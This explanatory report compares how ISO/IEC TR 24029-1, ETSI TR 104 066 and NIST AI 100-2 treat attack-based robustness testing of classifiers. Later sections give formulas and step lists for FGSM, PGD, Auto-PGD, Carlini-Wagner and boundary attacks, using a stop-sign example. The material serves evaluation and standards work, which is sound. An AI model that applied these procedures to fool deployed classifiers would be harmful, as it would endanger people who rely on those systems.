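# How ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST guidance treats attack-based robustness testing of AI

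## Attack-based testing and the documents that describe it

Attack-based testing measures how robust an AI model is by trying to make it fail. An attack algorithm or a human attacker repeatedly alters inputs until the model gives a wrong answer or time runs out, and the tester records how often the attack succeeds. An ordinary test instead runs a trained model on a fixed set of inputs and counts the errors. The technique of attack-based testing comes from adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on systems that learn from data. Standards bodies have since begun to describe it for people who design, evaluate and govern AI systems.

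The three documents discussed here describe attack-based testing, but none requires anyone to run an attack. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is a technical report, usually cited as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), numbered ETSI TR 104 066, catalogues testing techniques. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them.

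### A stop sign that a classifier misreads

Suppose a car has a camera and a classifier, a model that takes a picture of a road sign and returns a label such as "stop" or "speed limit". Someone puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A driver still sees a stop sign, but the classifier returns "speed limit". Vassilev and colleagues list this error among the well-known failures of computer vision, and describe an attack by Eykholt and colleagues that used similar stickers to fool a road-sign classifier in varied physical conditions.

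The picture of the altered sign is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation, which ETSI defines as a "semantically meaningless modification of an input". An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

In most research on the subject, the attacker alters the digital image directly rather than using stickers. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Anyone who can see inside a neural network can compute its gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the model towards an error. The attacker then shifts many pixels slightly in the harmful direction. Each shift may be too small for a person to notice, but their effects on the output add up.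 Vassilev and colleagues trace the gradient method to two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, who discovered it independently in 2013. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example". Researchers had fooled the simpler classifiers in spam filters as early as 2004.

### Whom the test imitates

A count of successful attacks means little unless the tester states the threat model, which describes the goal, capabilities and knowledge of the attacker the test represents.

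Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making a model produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information. The misread stop sign is an example of the second, which they call an integrity violation. They also list what an attacker might control, from the training data to the source code. To create an adversarial example, an attacker only needs to be able to alter the inputs that reach a finished model, or to send it queries and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this an evasion attack, to distinguish it from a poisoning attack, in which someone tampers with the model or its data during training.

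The attacker's knowledge matters most for the design of a test. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only query the model. ETSI uses the terms "full knowledge" and "zero knowledge" for the same distinction. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training.

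White-box tests assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, which few real attackers have. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are very strong, but explain that they are made to test how a system performs against a worst-case adversary. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these use only the interfaces available to any customer. Keeping the model's internals secret is still weak protection. An attacker can estimate the gradient from the confidence scores the model returns, or work from the labels alone, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the resulting examples against the target.

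A tester's access to a model depends partly on who the tester is. A developer can always run a white-box attack on its own model. An outside assessor may get only a query interface, and results obtained that way represent a weaker attacker.

### How large a change the test allows

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace the stop sign with a speed limit sign, and the classifier's "error" would then be the right answer. A test therefore needs a measure of how far the altered input lies from the original. Researchers usually take a norm, a rule that reduces the whole list of pixel changes to one number. ETSI names three as the most used:

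- L0 counts how many pixels changed at all.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The same alteration can be tiny by one norm and enormous by another. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and three invented alterations:

| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
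|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sticker shifts 400 pixels by 0.5 | 400 | 10 | 0.5 |

The faint haze in the top row and the single flipped pixel below it are the same size when measured by L2. The flipped pixel is a hundred times larger than the haze when measured by L∞, but the haze is ten thousand times larger when measured by L0.

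The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change a test allows, measured by a stated norm. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack may use any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. An L∞ budget of 0.03 would admit the haze and exclude the flipped pixel and the sticker, while an L0 budget of 500 would do the reverse. A robustness figure therefore cannot be compared with any other unless its norm and ε are given.

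How to choose ε is less clear. ETSI describes ε in the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a simple gradient attack, as "small enough to be undetected", and cites a value of 0.25 that the method's inventors used for a shallow classifier. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the full range for every pixel, which would be hard to miss in most photographs. The budget is a convention about what the test covers, and attackers have no reason to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. Cropping can change nearly every pixel value by a large amount, so a test with a small L∞ budget would not include it.

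Norms also suit some kinds of data better than others. Pixel brightness varies continuously, but text is made of separate words, and changing one can reverse a sentence's meaning. An attack on text has to preserve its meaning, and an attack that alters network traffic or program files has to keep them working.

Once the norm and budget are fixed, a tester can report accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after one particular attack. If the tester runs one attack on each of 1,000 pictures of signs and the model still classifies 700 correctly, its accuracy under that attack is 70%. Robust accuracy is a different quantity. It is the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, including changes that no attack has tried.

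### The three bodies and their documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national delegates. Within their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, subcommittee SC 42 handles artificial intelligence. SC 42 prepared the robustness report, a 31-page document published in March 2021. ISO sells it for 159 Swiss francs, while the ETSI and NIST documents are free. According to its scope statement, the report "provides background about existing methods to assess the robustness of neural networks". ISO/IEC use "robustness" broadly to mean an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", including changes in its surroundings and hardware faults as well as attacks.

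The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a technical committee called Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI). According to ETSI's *TC SAI* page, the committee works on defending AI systems from attack, countering threats that come from AI, and using AI for security. ETSI says the purpose of the committee's 32-page report on testing, published in July 2024, is to identify methods and techniques "appropriate for security testing of ML-based components" (ML stands for machine learning). The report covers tests of the model itself but not of its integration with the rest of a product, though ETSI notes that those tests are also necessary. ETSI adds that the techniques are relevant to robustness and safety as well as security.

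NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the current final edition of its report in March 2025. At well over a hundred pages, it is by far the longest of the three documents. Vassilev and colleagues, who come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and security, wrote its taxonomy and terminology to give the field a common language and to inform other standards and later practice guides. Besides testing, the report covers poisoning, theft of private data and attacks on chatbots. It concentrates on attackers and leaves out ordinary inaccuracy, so it uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than ISO/IEC does.

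### Why none of the three sets a requirement

In ISO, IEC and ETSI drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement that a product or organisation must meet to claim conformity, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. An auditor can check conformity against the "shall" clauses in a standard. Technical reports from these bodies are informative and contain no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify anything against them. A company can truthfully state that it used methods from a technical report, but not that it complies with the report.

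The opening pages of the ISO/IEC report fit that description. The scope covers only background, and there are no normative references, meaning other documents whose content a user would have to follow. In a technical report, phrases that sound like orders, such as ISO/IEC's statement that robustness goals "need to be well defined", are advice about good method. In the cover note to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the Danish issue of the same text, Danish Standards explicitly classes it as "DS-information", a category for publications that do not have the status of a standard. Catalogues can mislead because ISO/IEC list the report at the stage "International Standard published", a general label for finished documents, beside the words "Technical Report".

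CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted the text unchanged in December 2023. Their version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is also a technical report, not a harmonised standard, which is the kind the European Commission requests to support an EU law.

ETSI make the same point through their choice of verbs. The report's front matter lists the verbs that have a defined meaning in it, including "should", "may", "will" and "can" but not "shall". ETSI allow "must" in their documents only in direct quotation. The scope does recommend that testers combine techniques for generating test cases, judging the results and deciding when they have tested enough. ETSI also disclaim any warranty that the document is technically sufficient or complies with any law.

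Readers might mistake NIST's guidance for regulation because NIST, unlike ISO/IEC and ETSI, is a government agency. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their document "does not establish any legal standard or any other legal requirement" and offers no legal defence to those who follow it. It contains recommended practices, and their use "remains voluntary". Vassilev and colleagues also do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, which they consider too dependent on the application.

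ISO/IEC and ETSI also write requirements. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is a full International Standard on mathematical proof methods, and ETSI (2026) announced a European standard, EN 304 223, with baseline security requirements for AI.

### Whether the documents are still current

As of December 2026, the ISO/IEC and ETSI reports do not appear to have been revised since they were first published. In July 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the 2021 edition of its report as published. In January 2026, a retailer's catalogue listed version 1.1.1 of the ETSI report as the latest edition, and no later version seems to have replaced it. Both reports predate much of the recent growth in AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

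NIST is preparing to replace its report, which it revises often. The preceding edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), came out only a year before the current one. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, numbered SP 2400-102 E2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), was written by Hamin and four colleagues, all of whom also co-wrote the 2025 edition. It builds on what the announcement calls the "historical" AI 100-2 series. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. Its abstract is almost identical to the 2025 one, but refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" systems instead of "AI systems".

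Comments on the draft close on 18 December 2026. The 2025 edition remains the final text for now, since NIST's page for it had no withdrawal notice in mid-November. The page noted only a corrected file and an error in the index of attacks.

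## Where ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 places attacks among robustness methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 sorts methods for assessing a neural network's robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones, with no separate class for attack algorithms. Its overview of methods mentions adversarial examples only as a symptom of defects in neural networks and as one kind of test data. Anyone citing the report to support an attack-based test therefore has to work out which class the test belongs to, and the choice affects what the result can show.

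### Keeping up a level of performance

ISO/IEC defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain "its level of performance under any circumstances". No useful system can do this literally, since no classifier can read a road sign in complete darkness, so the tester has to decide how robust the system needs to be, and against what. ISO/IEC mainly considers how a system performs on atypical data compared with data from normal operation.

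The definition of robustness concerns whether a system keeps its level of performance, however low that level is. Suppose one sign classifier gets 60% of pictures right in all conditions, while another gets 95% right on ordinary pictures and 70% under attack. The first is more robust by this definition, although the second is more accurate even under attack.

ISO/IEC also warn against vague goals. Their example of a vague goal is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network could meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on whether the new inputs come from the domain it was built for. Their improved version limits the goal to inputs from the same domain, whether "physically realizable" or hypothetical, and points to a list of metrics. Hypothetical inputs would include digital alterations that no camera could record, so the goal allows most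 attacks in the research literature. But it still lacks a perturbation budget, a threat model and a pass mark, all of which an attack-based test needs.

### From a goal to a decision

ISO/IEC describe a typical assessment in six steps:

1. State the goals. The tester chooses the targets of the test, the metrics and the criteria for the final decision, which stakeholders may then have to approve.
2. Plan the tests. The tester selects methods, usually several in combination, and settles the test environment, the data and the edge cases. All this goes into a written protocol, along with the reasons for the design. For its contents, ISO/IEC refer readers to the plan that researchers write before a clinical trial of a medical device.
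3. Conduct the tests, in the real world, in a simulation or in both.
4. Analyse the outcomes with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis.
6. Decide whether the system has met the objectives. If it has not, go back to whichever earlier step needs changing.

An attack-based test fits easily into this sequence. The tester chooses the norm, the budget ε and the threat model in the first two steps, runs the attack in the third, and calculates accuracy under attack in the fourth. ISO/IEC do not mention these settings in the workflow, so the tester has to add them.

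The return loop in step 6 could let a team weaken the test until its network passes. As examples of what to change after a failure, ISO/IEC suggest adding goals, modifying metrics, measuring other aspects and planning new tests, all of which change the assessment rather than the network. A team whose classifier fails at ε = 0.03 could reduce the perturbation budget to 0.01 and pass. The written protocol offers some protection, because a reader who sees both versions can tell that the team reduced the budget after the first result.

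### What each class of method delivers

Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets. They suit questions such as how many defective units a factory's inspection system lets through. ISO/IEC ask the tester for suitable data, a fixed model setting (such as numerical precision), appropriate metrics and a statistical test for the decision. The model's setting also matters for attacks. Developers often compress a network before installing it in a device, so an attack on the uncompressed version tests a slightly different model.

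ISO/IEC describe two ways to decide whether a system is robust, and they can give different results. One is to set a threshold that a metric has to reach on the test data. The other, a contrastive measure, compares performance on a reference dataset with performance on data that represent the changed circumstances, and counts the system as robust if the drop is small enough. With a threshold of 65%, the classifier that fell from 95% to 70% would pass and the steady 60% one would fail. With a maximum drop of ten percentage points, the results would be reversed. ISO/IEC recommend no figure for either rule, on the grounds that different organisations and situations call for different goals.

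Most of the clause on statistical methods is a list of metrics, from root mean square error to the many ratios computed from true and false positives. The list includes no attack algorithms, but some of its advice applies to attack results. ISO/IEC warn that a single metric may not show which classes a model gets wrong, and describe the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model returned each label for each true label. For example, if 50 of 1,000 test pictures show stop signs and an attack makes the classifier misread only those 50, its accuracy is still 95%, but the confusion matrix would show that it missed every stop sign.

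Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole domain, for example that a system always stays within its safety bounds. ISO/IEC consider them especially good for assessing stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input varies. A system can be stable without being robust. For example, a classifier that calls every sign "stop" is perfectly stable, but its accuracy is very low on a road with few stop signs. ISO/IEC still regard stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes outputs more predictable.

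Empirical methods rely on "experimentation, observation and expert judgement". They suit questions such as whether a system's behaviour in a given scenario is satisfactory. Statistical methods also work by observation, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that they chose to separate the two, using reproducibility as the criterion. A statistical method yields a measure that others can reproduce from the same dataset, whereas an empirical method may not, because it includes subjective assessment. Even a reproducible statistical result can depend on someone's opinion about which data to use, since ISO/IEC also write that no general method exists for judging whether a test dataset is relevant and that the decision often rests on human judgement.

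ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 treats each of these methods as a partial indicator of robustness, so an evaluator has to combine several. It says that the variety of inputs used in testing is unlikely to be large enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance". Proofs are also limited, because the evaluator usually has to approximate when the network is large.

### Adversarial examples as built-in malfunctions

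ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 addresses adversarial examples most directly in a short passage after the six steps. It states that systems relying heavily on neural networks, especially deep ones, "bear built-in malfunctions", which researchers have exposed by feeding adversarial examples to object recognition systems. These malfunctions are "not simple to 'fix'", and the measures researchers have found to make networks more robust to adversarial examples work "to a certain degree only".

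The bibliography of the Russian edition, ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), lists the sources for these remarks. ISO/IEC cite a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy for the demonstration on object recognition. That paper introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method, so the passage relies on a particular attack without naming it. ISO/IEC cite two works from 2017 and 2019 for the limits of defences, one of them a survey of attacks and defences by Yuan and colleagues. The pessimism about defences therefore rests on research at least seven years old, and the passage contains no figures to compare with later results.

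ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 uses the word "malfunction", which places the fault in the network rather than in the attacker's cleverness. On this view, searching for adversarial examples is ordinary defect testing, and a developer has reason to do it even if nobody is likely to attack the product. This is a fairly strong argument for attack-based tests, but the document does not recommend any.

According to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, if testers detect such a malfunction, the system "is able to signal a problem" when it later meets an associated input pattern. This requires someone to build a detector for the pattern, and the detector helps only with patterns similar to those found. An attack algorithm can generate new adversarial examples as long as the underlying weakness remains, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it.

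A few lines later, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 mentions adversarial examples again, in a list of matters to consider when choosing test data. The list includes "adversarial and other examples that explore hypothetic domain extremes", the scale and diversity of the data, and the choice between real and synthetic data. The document does not cover the details of data sourcing. Treating adversarial examples as data has a practical drawback. A team can store the altered pictures that fooled last year's classifier and run them on this year's. If the new classifier gets them right, that only shows that it handles those pictures, and a new search might within minutes find others that fool it. A full attack-based test repeats the search on each model.

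### Field trials, benchmarks and an annex on perturbations

After a general introduction, the clause on empirical methods has three subclauses: field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking of neural networks. None has a heading about attack algorithms or red teams, although attacks might seem to belong among methods that involve experiment. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Umelá inteligencia (AI) Hodnotenie robustnosti neurónových sietí* (2024), has the same headings.

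ISO/IEC define a field trial as a trial of a new system "in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users. Such a trial can reveal problems missing from laboratory datasets, such as glare on a camera or users who stand in the wrong place. It is a poor way to learn about attacks, because attackers may not appear during the trial, and they create situations outside the system's intended use.

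The free preview of the report ends early in the clause on formal methods, so the contents list and bibliography are the only public guide to the empirical clause and to Annex A, which covers data perturbation in about five pages. ISO/IEC appear to have numbered most of the bibliography in order of citation. In ГОСТ Р's copy, the entries after those on formal methods cover trials and comparisons of finished systems: automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot at a train station, fungicide scheduling for Irish winter wheat, machine translation, and face recognition. None of their titles mentions an attack.

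The next group of entries, which probably belongs to Annex A, opens with the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples. The next thirteen entries cover physical causes of bad images, such as camera shake, atmospheric turbulence and sensor noise. Seventeen entries on attacks and defences follow, nearly all about voice and audio systems. GOST R lists work on hidden voice commands, DolphinAttack (which uses inaudible commands), CommanderSong, and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks against speech-to-text systems.

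ISO/IEC therefore knew about attack methods in 2021, at least for sound. The titles do not show whether the annex explains how to run these attacks or cites them as examples of what can go wrong with audio data. Even if it gave full instructions, the classification would change little, because ISO/IEC mark the annex as informative and present its subject as perturbation of data, separately from the clauses on methods.

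### Three tests that are hard to place

A projected-gradient attack on 1,000 pictures of road signs is a statistical test by ISO/IEC's own criterion. The attack follows the gradient in many small steps and, whenever a step would exceed the budget, moves the image back inside it. Somebody has to choose the budget, the number of steps and the size of each step, but these choices don't make the test empirical. ISO/IEC also allow human judgement in the choice of data for statistical methods, and they class a method as empirical when subjective assessment prevents others from reproducing the result. Another tester with the same model, pictures, settings and random seed should get practically the same figure.

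The attack is an odd member of that class, however. A contrastive measure uses data "representative of the targeted changes of circumstances", such as pictures taken in fog, whereas the attack builds a separate set of bad cases for each model, and these do not represent conditions the model would meet by chance. This limits how far the usual statistics apply. If the model still classifies 700 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 73%. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of pictures, but not for the possibility that a stronger attack would have fooled the model on 200 more of them. ISO/IEC associate statistical methods with "a certain level of confidence in the results", but here that confidence covers only the first kind of uncertainty.

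A human red team, a group of people who try to make the model fail as real attackers would, fits the empirical class much better. Its results depend on its members' skill and imagination, so a second team might find twice as many failures. ISO/IEC note that statistical methods can be used to analyse empirical data even when the data are not reproducible, so a red team can legitimately report a success rate such as 40 in 500 attempts. However, red teaming does not match any of the headings in the empirical clause. It is not a trial in intended conditions, and it is not a benchmark unless several models face the same attempts. Rerunning the team's recorded successful inputs on a new version of the model is a statistical test, even though the inputs are the same.

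Solvers are the hardest methods to classify. A solver is a program that translates the network's calculations into mathematical constraints and looks for an input that satisfies them. For an image x and a classifier f, the tester asks whether f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. ISO/IEC put solvers among the formal methods, but when the answer is no, some solvers return a counterexample, an altered image within ε of x that receives a different label. If the original label was right, this counterexample is an adversarial example, the same thing an attack looks for.

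The Azerbaijani edition of ISO/IEC's later standard on formal methods, AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), has a distinction that helps here. Complete verifiers either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers work with approximations and may fail to prove a property that in fact holds. Leaving aside rounding errors and time limits, they compare with attacks as follows:

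| Method | If an adversarial example exists within the budget | If none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | May find it | Finds nothing |
| Incomplete verifier | Gives no proof | May prove that none exists |
| Complete verifier | Returns one | Proves that none exists |

A successful attack and a complete verifier's counterexample are equally good evidence of a failure, because anyone can check either one by running the altered image through the model. The methods differ in what they can establish about a model that does not fail. ISO/IEC's classes are therefore more useful to a tester trying to support a claim of robustness than to one trying to refute it.

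### The standard for formal methods

In August 2023 ISO/IEC published part 2 of the series, an International Standard on the formal class, which explains how to "select, apply and manage" formal methods to prove robustness properties. ISO/IEC singled out these methods because, according to the introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The user models the system's possible behaviours, states a requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One of ISO/IEC's examples is checking whether a network that labels an image "car" would change the label if any one pixel changed (an L0 budget of 1, in the terms used for attacks).

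Part 2 does include deliberate attacks as one source of perturbation, alongside faulty sensors and changes in the environment. According to AZSTAND, assessing robustness to a perturbation requires a function that describes it, with at least one parameter that has a stated minimum and maximum. Blur is easy to describe this way. Drops of water on a lens are harder, and a tester may only be able to illustrate them by laying masks over the picture. Stickers on a stop sign are difficult for the same reason, since the function would have to cover every sticker the tester wants to rule out.

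Proofs are also limited in scope. Most properties that users verify are local. A proof might show that one picture of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to five degrees, but guarantee nothing about another picture. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, so the guarantee may not hold for the network as deployed. Most importantly, according to AZSTAND, complete verifiers are not effective on networks accurate enough for complex datasets. Incomplete verifiers can handle much larger networks. The simplest approximation can process millions of neurons in a few seconds, but is often too coarse to prove the property the user wants.

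For many networks in practical use, then, an attack may be the only way to get a concrete answer about robustness within a given budget, but it can only show that the network is not robust. The standard allows evidence besides formal methods, which in AZSTAND's text do not replace statistical testing or field trials during verification and validation. But part 2 has no procedure for choosing an attack, setting its strength or reporting its results.

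ISO/IEC have since drafted a third part, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, which could cover a projected-gradient test. They do not appear to have announced a part on empirical methods, so human red teaming still has no standard of its own in the series.

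## The attack methods listed in ETSI TR 104 066

Unlike the ISO/IEC series, ETSI TR 104 066 contains a catalogue of attack algorithms with their formulas. It compares twenty methods in an overview table and describes nineteen of them separately. The catalogue explains how each attack works and roughly what computing resources it needs, but not how reliably it finds an adversarial example when one exists.

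### Attacks as a source of test cases

ETSI presents attacks as one of several ways to produce test cases, which are inputs meant to expose a vulnerability in a model. The tester uses a test oracle to judge whether the model passed and a stop criterion to determine when testing may end. The other techniques come from ordinary software testing. Coverage-guided fuzzing randomly alters existing inputs, for instance by adding white noise to a picture, to find alterations that put the network into a new state. Metamorphic testing relies on a known relation between outputs. For example, sin x must equal sin(x + 2π), so a program that returns two different values has a fault, even if nobody knows the correct value. Differential testing gives the same input to two systems and treats different outputs as a sign of error.

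An attack should change the input so little that the correct answer stays the same, which lets the tester check the output against the original label.

ETSI's table sorts the attacks first by the attacker's knowledge and then by how they search. Full-knowledge attacks are either gradient-based or gradient-free. Zero-knowledge attacks train a surrogate model (a stand-in the attacker can inspect), estimate the gradient from queries, or search without any gradient. The table has no rows for partial knowledge.

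ETSI's classification of some attacks is doubtful. It lists universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that fool a model on almost any input, under zero knowledge, but describes computing them with DeepFool, which it lists as a full-knowledge attack. A tester with only a query interface could not run that method as described. One of the "gradient-free" methods trains a second network on the target model's loss, which ordinarily requires gradients.

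### One step along the gradient

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. For a targeted attack, the tester computes the loss for the target label instead of y and subtracts the step. ETSI gives both formulas, although its overview table lists FGSM as targeted only.

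A model with three pixels and two classes is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its weights are (2, −1, 1) and its bias is −0.6, and that a positive score means "stop" and a negative one "speed limit". The picture is a stop sign, so a higher loss means a lower score. The attack therefore lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.1:

| | Pixels | Score |
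|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| After FGSM | (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) | 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.0 − 0.6 = −0.1 |

The score fell by 0.4, which flips the class. This drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (2 + 1 + 1), so any ε above 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 flips the class. At ε = 0.05 the score would stay at 0.1 and the attack would fail. That failure would be conclusive for this model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that FGSM is exact for such linear classifiers, meaning that no other change within the same ε limit lowers the score more.

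The sum of the weights' sizes grows with the number of pixels, so the same ε can change the model's output more when the image is larger. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25, the value ETSI cites. The digits consist almost entirely of ink and blank paper, so people can still read them after such a change. For a photograph, the researchers changed each pixel by only the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

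### Many small steps

A neural network is not linear, so the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes it again after every small step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by the step size α.
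3. Apply Π, the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point.

ETSI calls the procedure the basic iterative method when it starts from the original image and PGD when it starts from a noisy one.

The number of steps in a PGD attack affects the measured accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to test models and to defend them through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. One defended model classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures. With ε fixed at 8 of 255 brightness levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8%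 under twenty. Another defended model, which classified handwritten digits, had an accuracy of 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of twenty starting points.

The step size α matters too, and ETSI warns that PGD needs "careful and precise parameter-tuning". As a remedy it points to the parameter-free version, Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They found that with a fixed step size the loss soon stops rising, so a tester gains little by running PGD for longer. Auto-PGD starts with large steps, to explore the whole permitted region, and shortens them when progress slows:

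1. Begin with a step size of 2ε.
2. At each iteration, compute an ordinary PGD step, then combine 75% of that move with 25% of the previous one. The second part is called momentum.
3. Check progress at fixed points in the run. With 100 iterations, the formula for these checkpoints puts them at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged.
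5. After halving, return to the most damaging image found so far.

With Auto-PGD, the tester chooses only the budget, the loss and the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. Using the standard cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with Auto-PGD, only slightly lower than the 54.8% with the strongest single version of PGD. The main benefit is that a tester cannot pick a bad step size.

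The choice of loss made a bigger difference. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks almost to zero and no longer guides the attack. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss based on a ratio of differences between the model's raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio. With that loss, average accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.5%. ETSI's summary of Auto-PGD covers the step size, momentum and restarts but omits the loss, so a tester who followed it could miss the larger part of the improvement.

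### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD look for the worst input within a given budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes the model towards t, because f is positive until the model returns that label. In their preferred version, f(x′) is the highest raw score of any other class minus the score of t, or zero once t is ahead. The L2 attack runs as follows:

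1. Write each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can adjust w freely and never has to clip a pixel.
2. Pick a value for the constant c and minimise the sum by gradient descent.
3. If the model does not return t, raise c. If it does, try a lower c, since a large one leads to a larger change than necessary.
4. Keep the smallest successful change.

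A single run of the attack is enough to measure accuracy at every budget ε. If the attack has found a distance for each of 1,000 pictures, accuracy under attack at a given ε is the share of pictures whose distance is larger than ε. But the search is slow. When comparing objective functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps for one picture and one target, whereas FGSM takes a single step.

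ETSI writes that the Carlini and Wagner attack has no upper bound on the perturbation and "hence, it always succeeds". The lack of a bound makes success possible, but the search can still fail. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. With some of the other objective functions they tried, it reached the hardest target label in fewer than a fifth of cases. In a test with a perturbation budget of ε, the attack also fails if it needs a change larger than ε.

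### Searching without a gradient

The boundary attack needs only the label that a model returns. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they argue that such attacks suit systems like autonomous cars, whose internal workings an outsider cannot observe. The attack tries to minimise ‖x′ − x‖ while keeping the label of x′ wrong:

1. Add a large random change to the original, so that the model misclassifies it.
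2. Move the altered image back towards the original until it is close to the decision boundary, where the label would become right again.
3. Propose a small random step along the boundary and query the model. Keep the step if the label is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat, adjusting the size of the steps, and return the closest misclassified image.

On standard vision tasks, Brendel and his co-authors found changes about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. Their method needs many queries, and later researchers have worked to reduce the number. Some methods compare two directions of attack by locating the boundary precisely along each. *ADBA* (2024) describes a comparison that takes fewer queries. It tries both directions at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, that direction is better.

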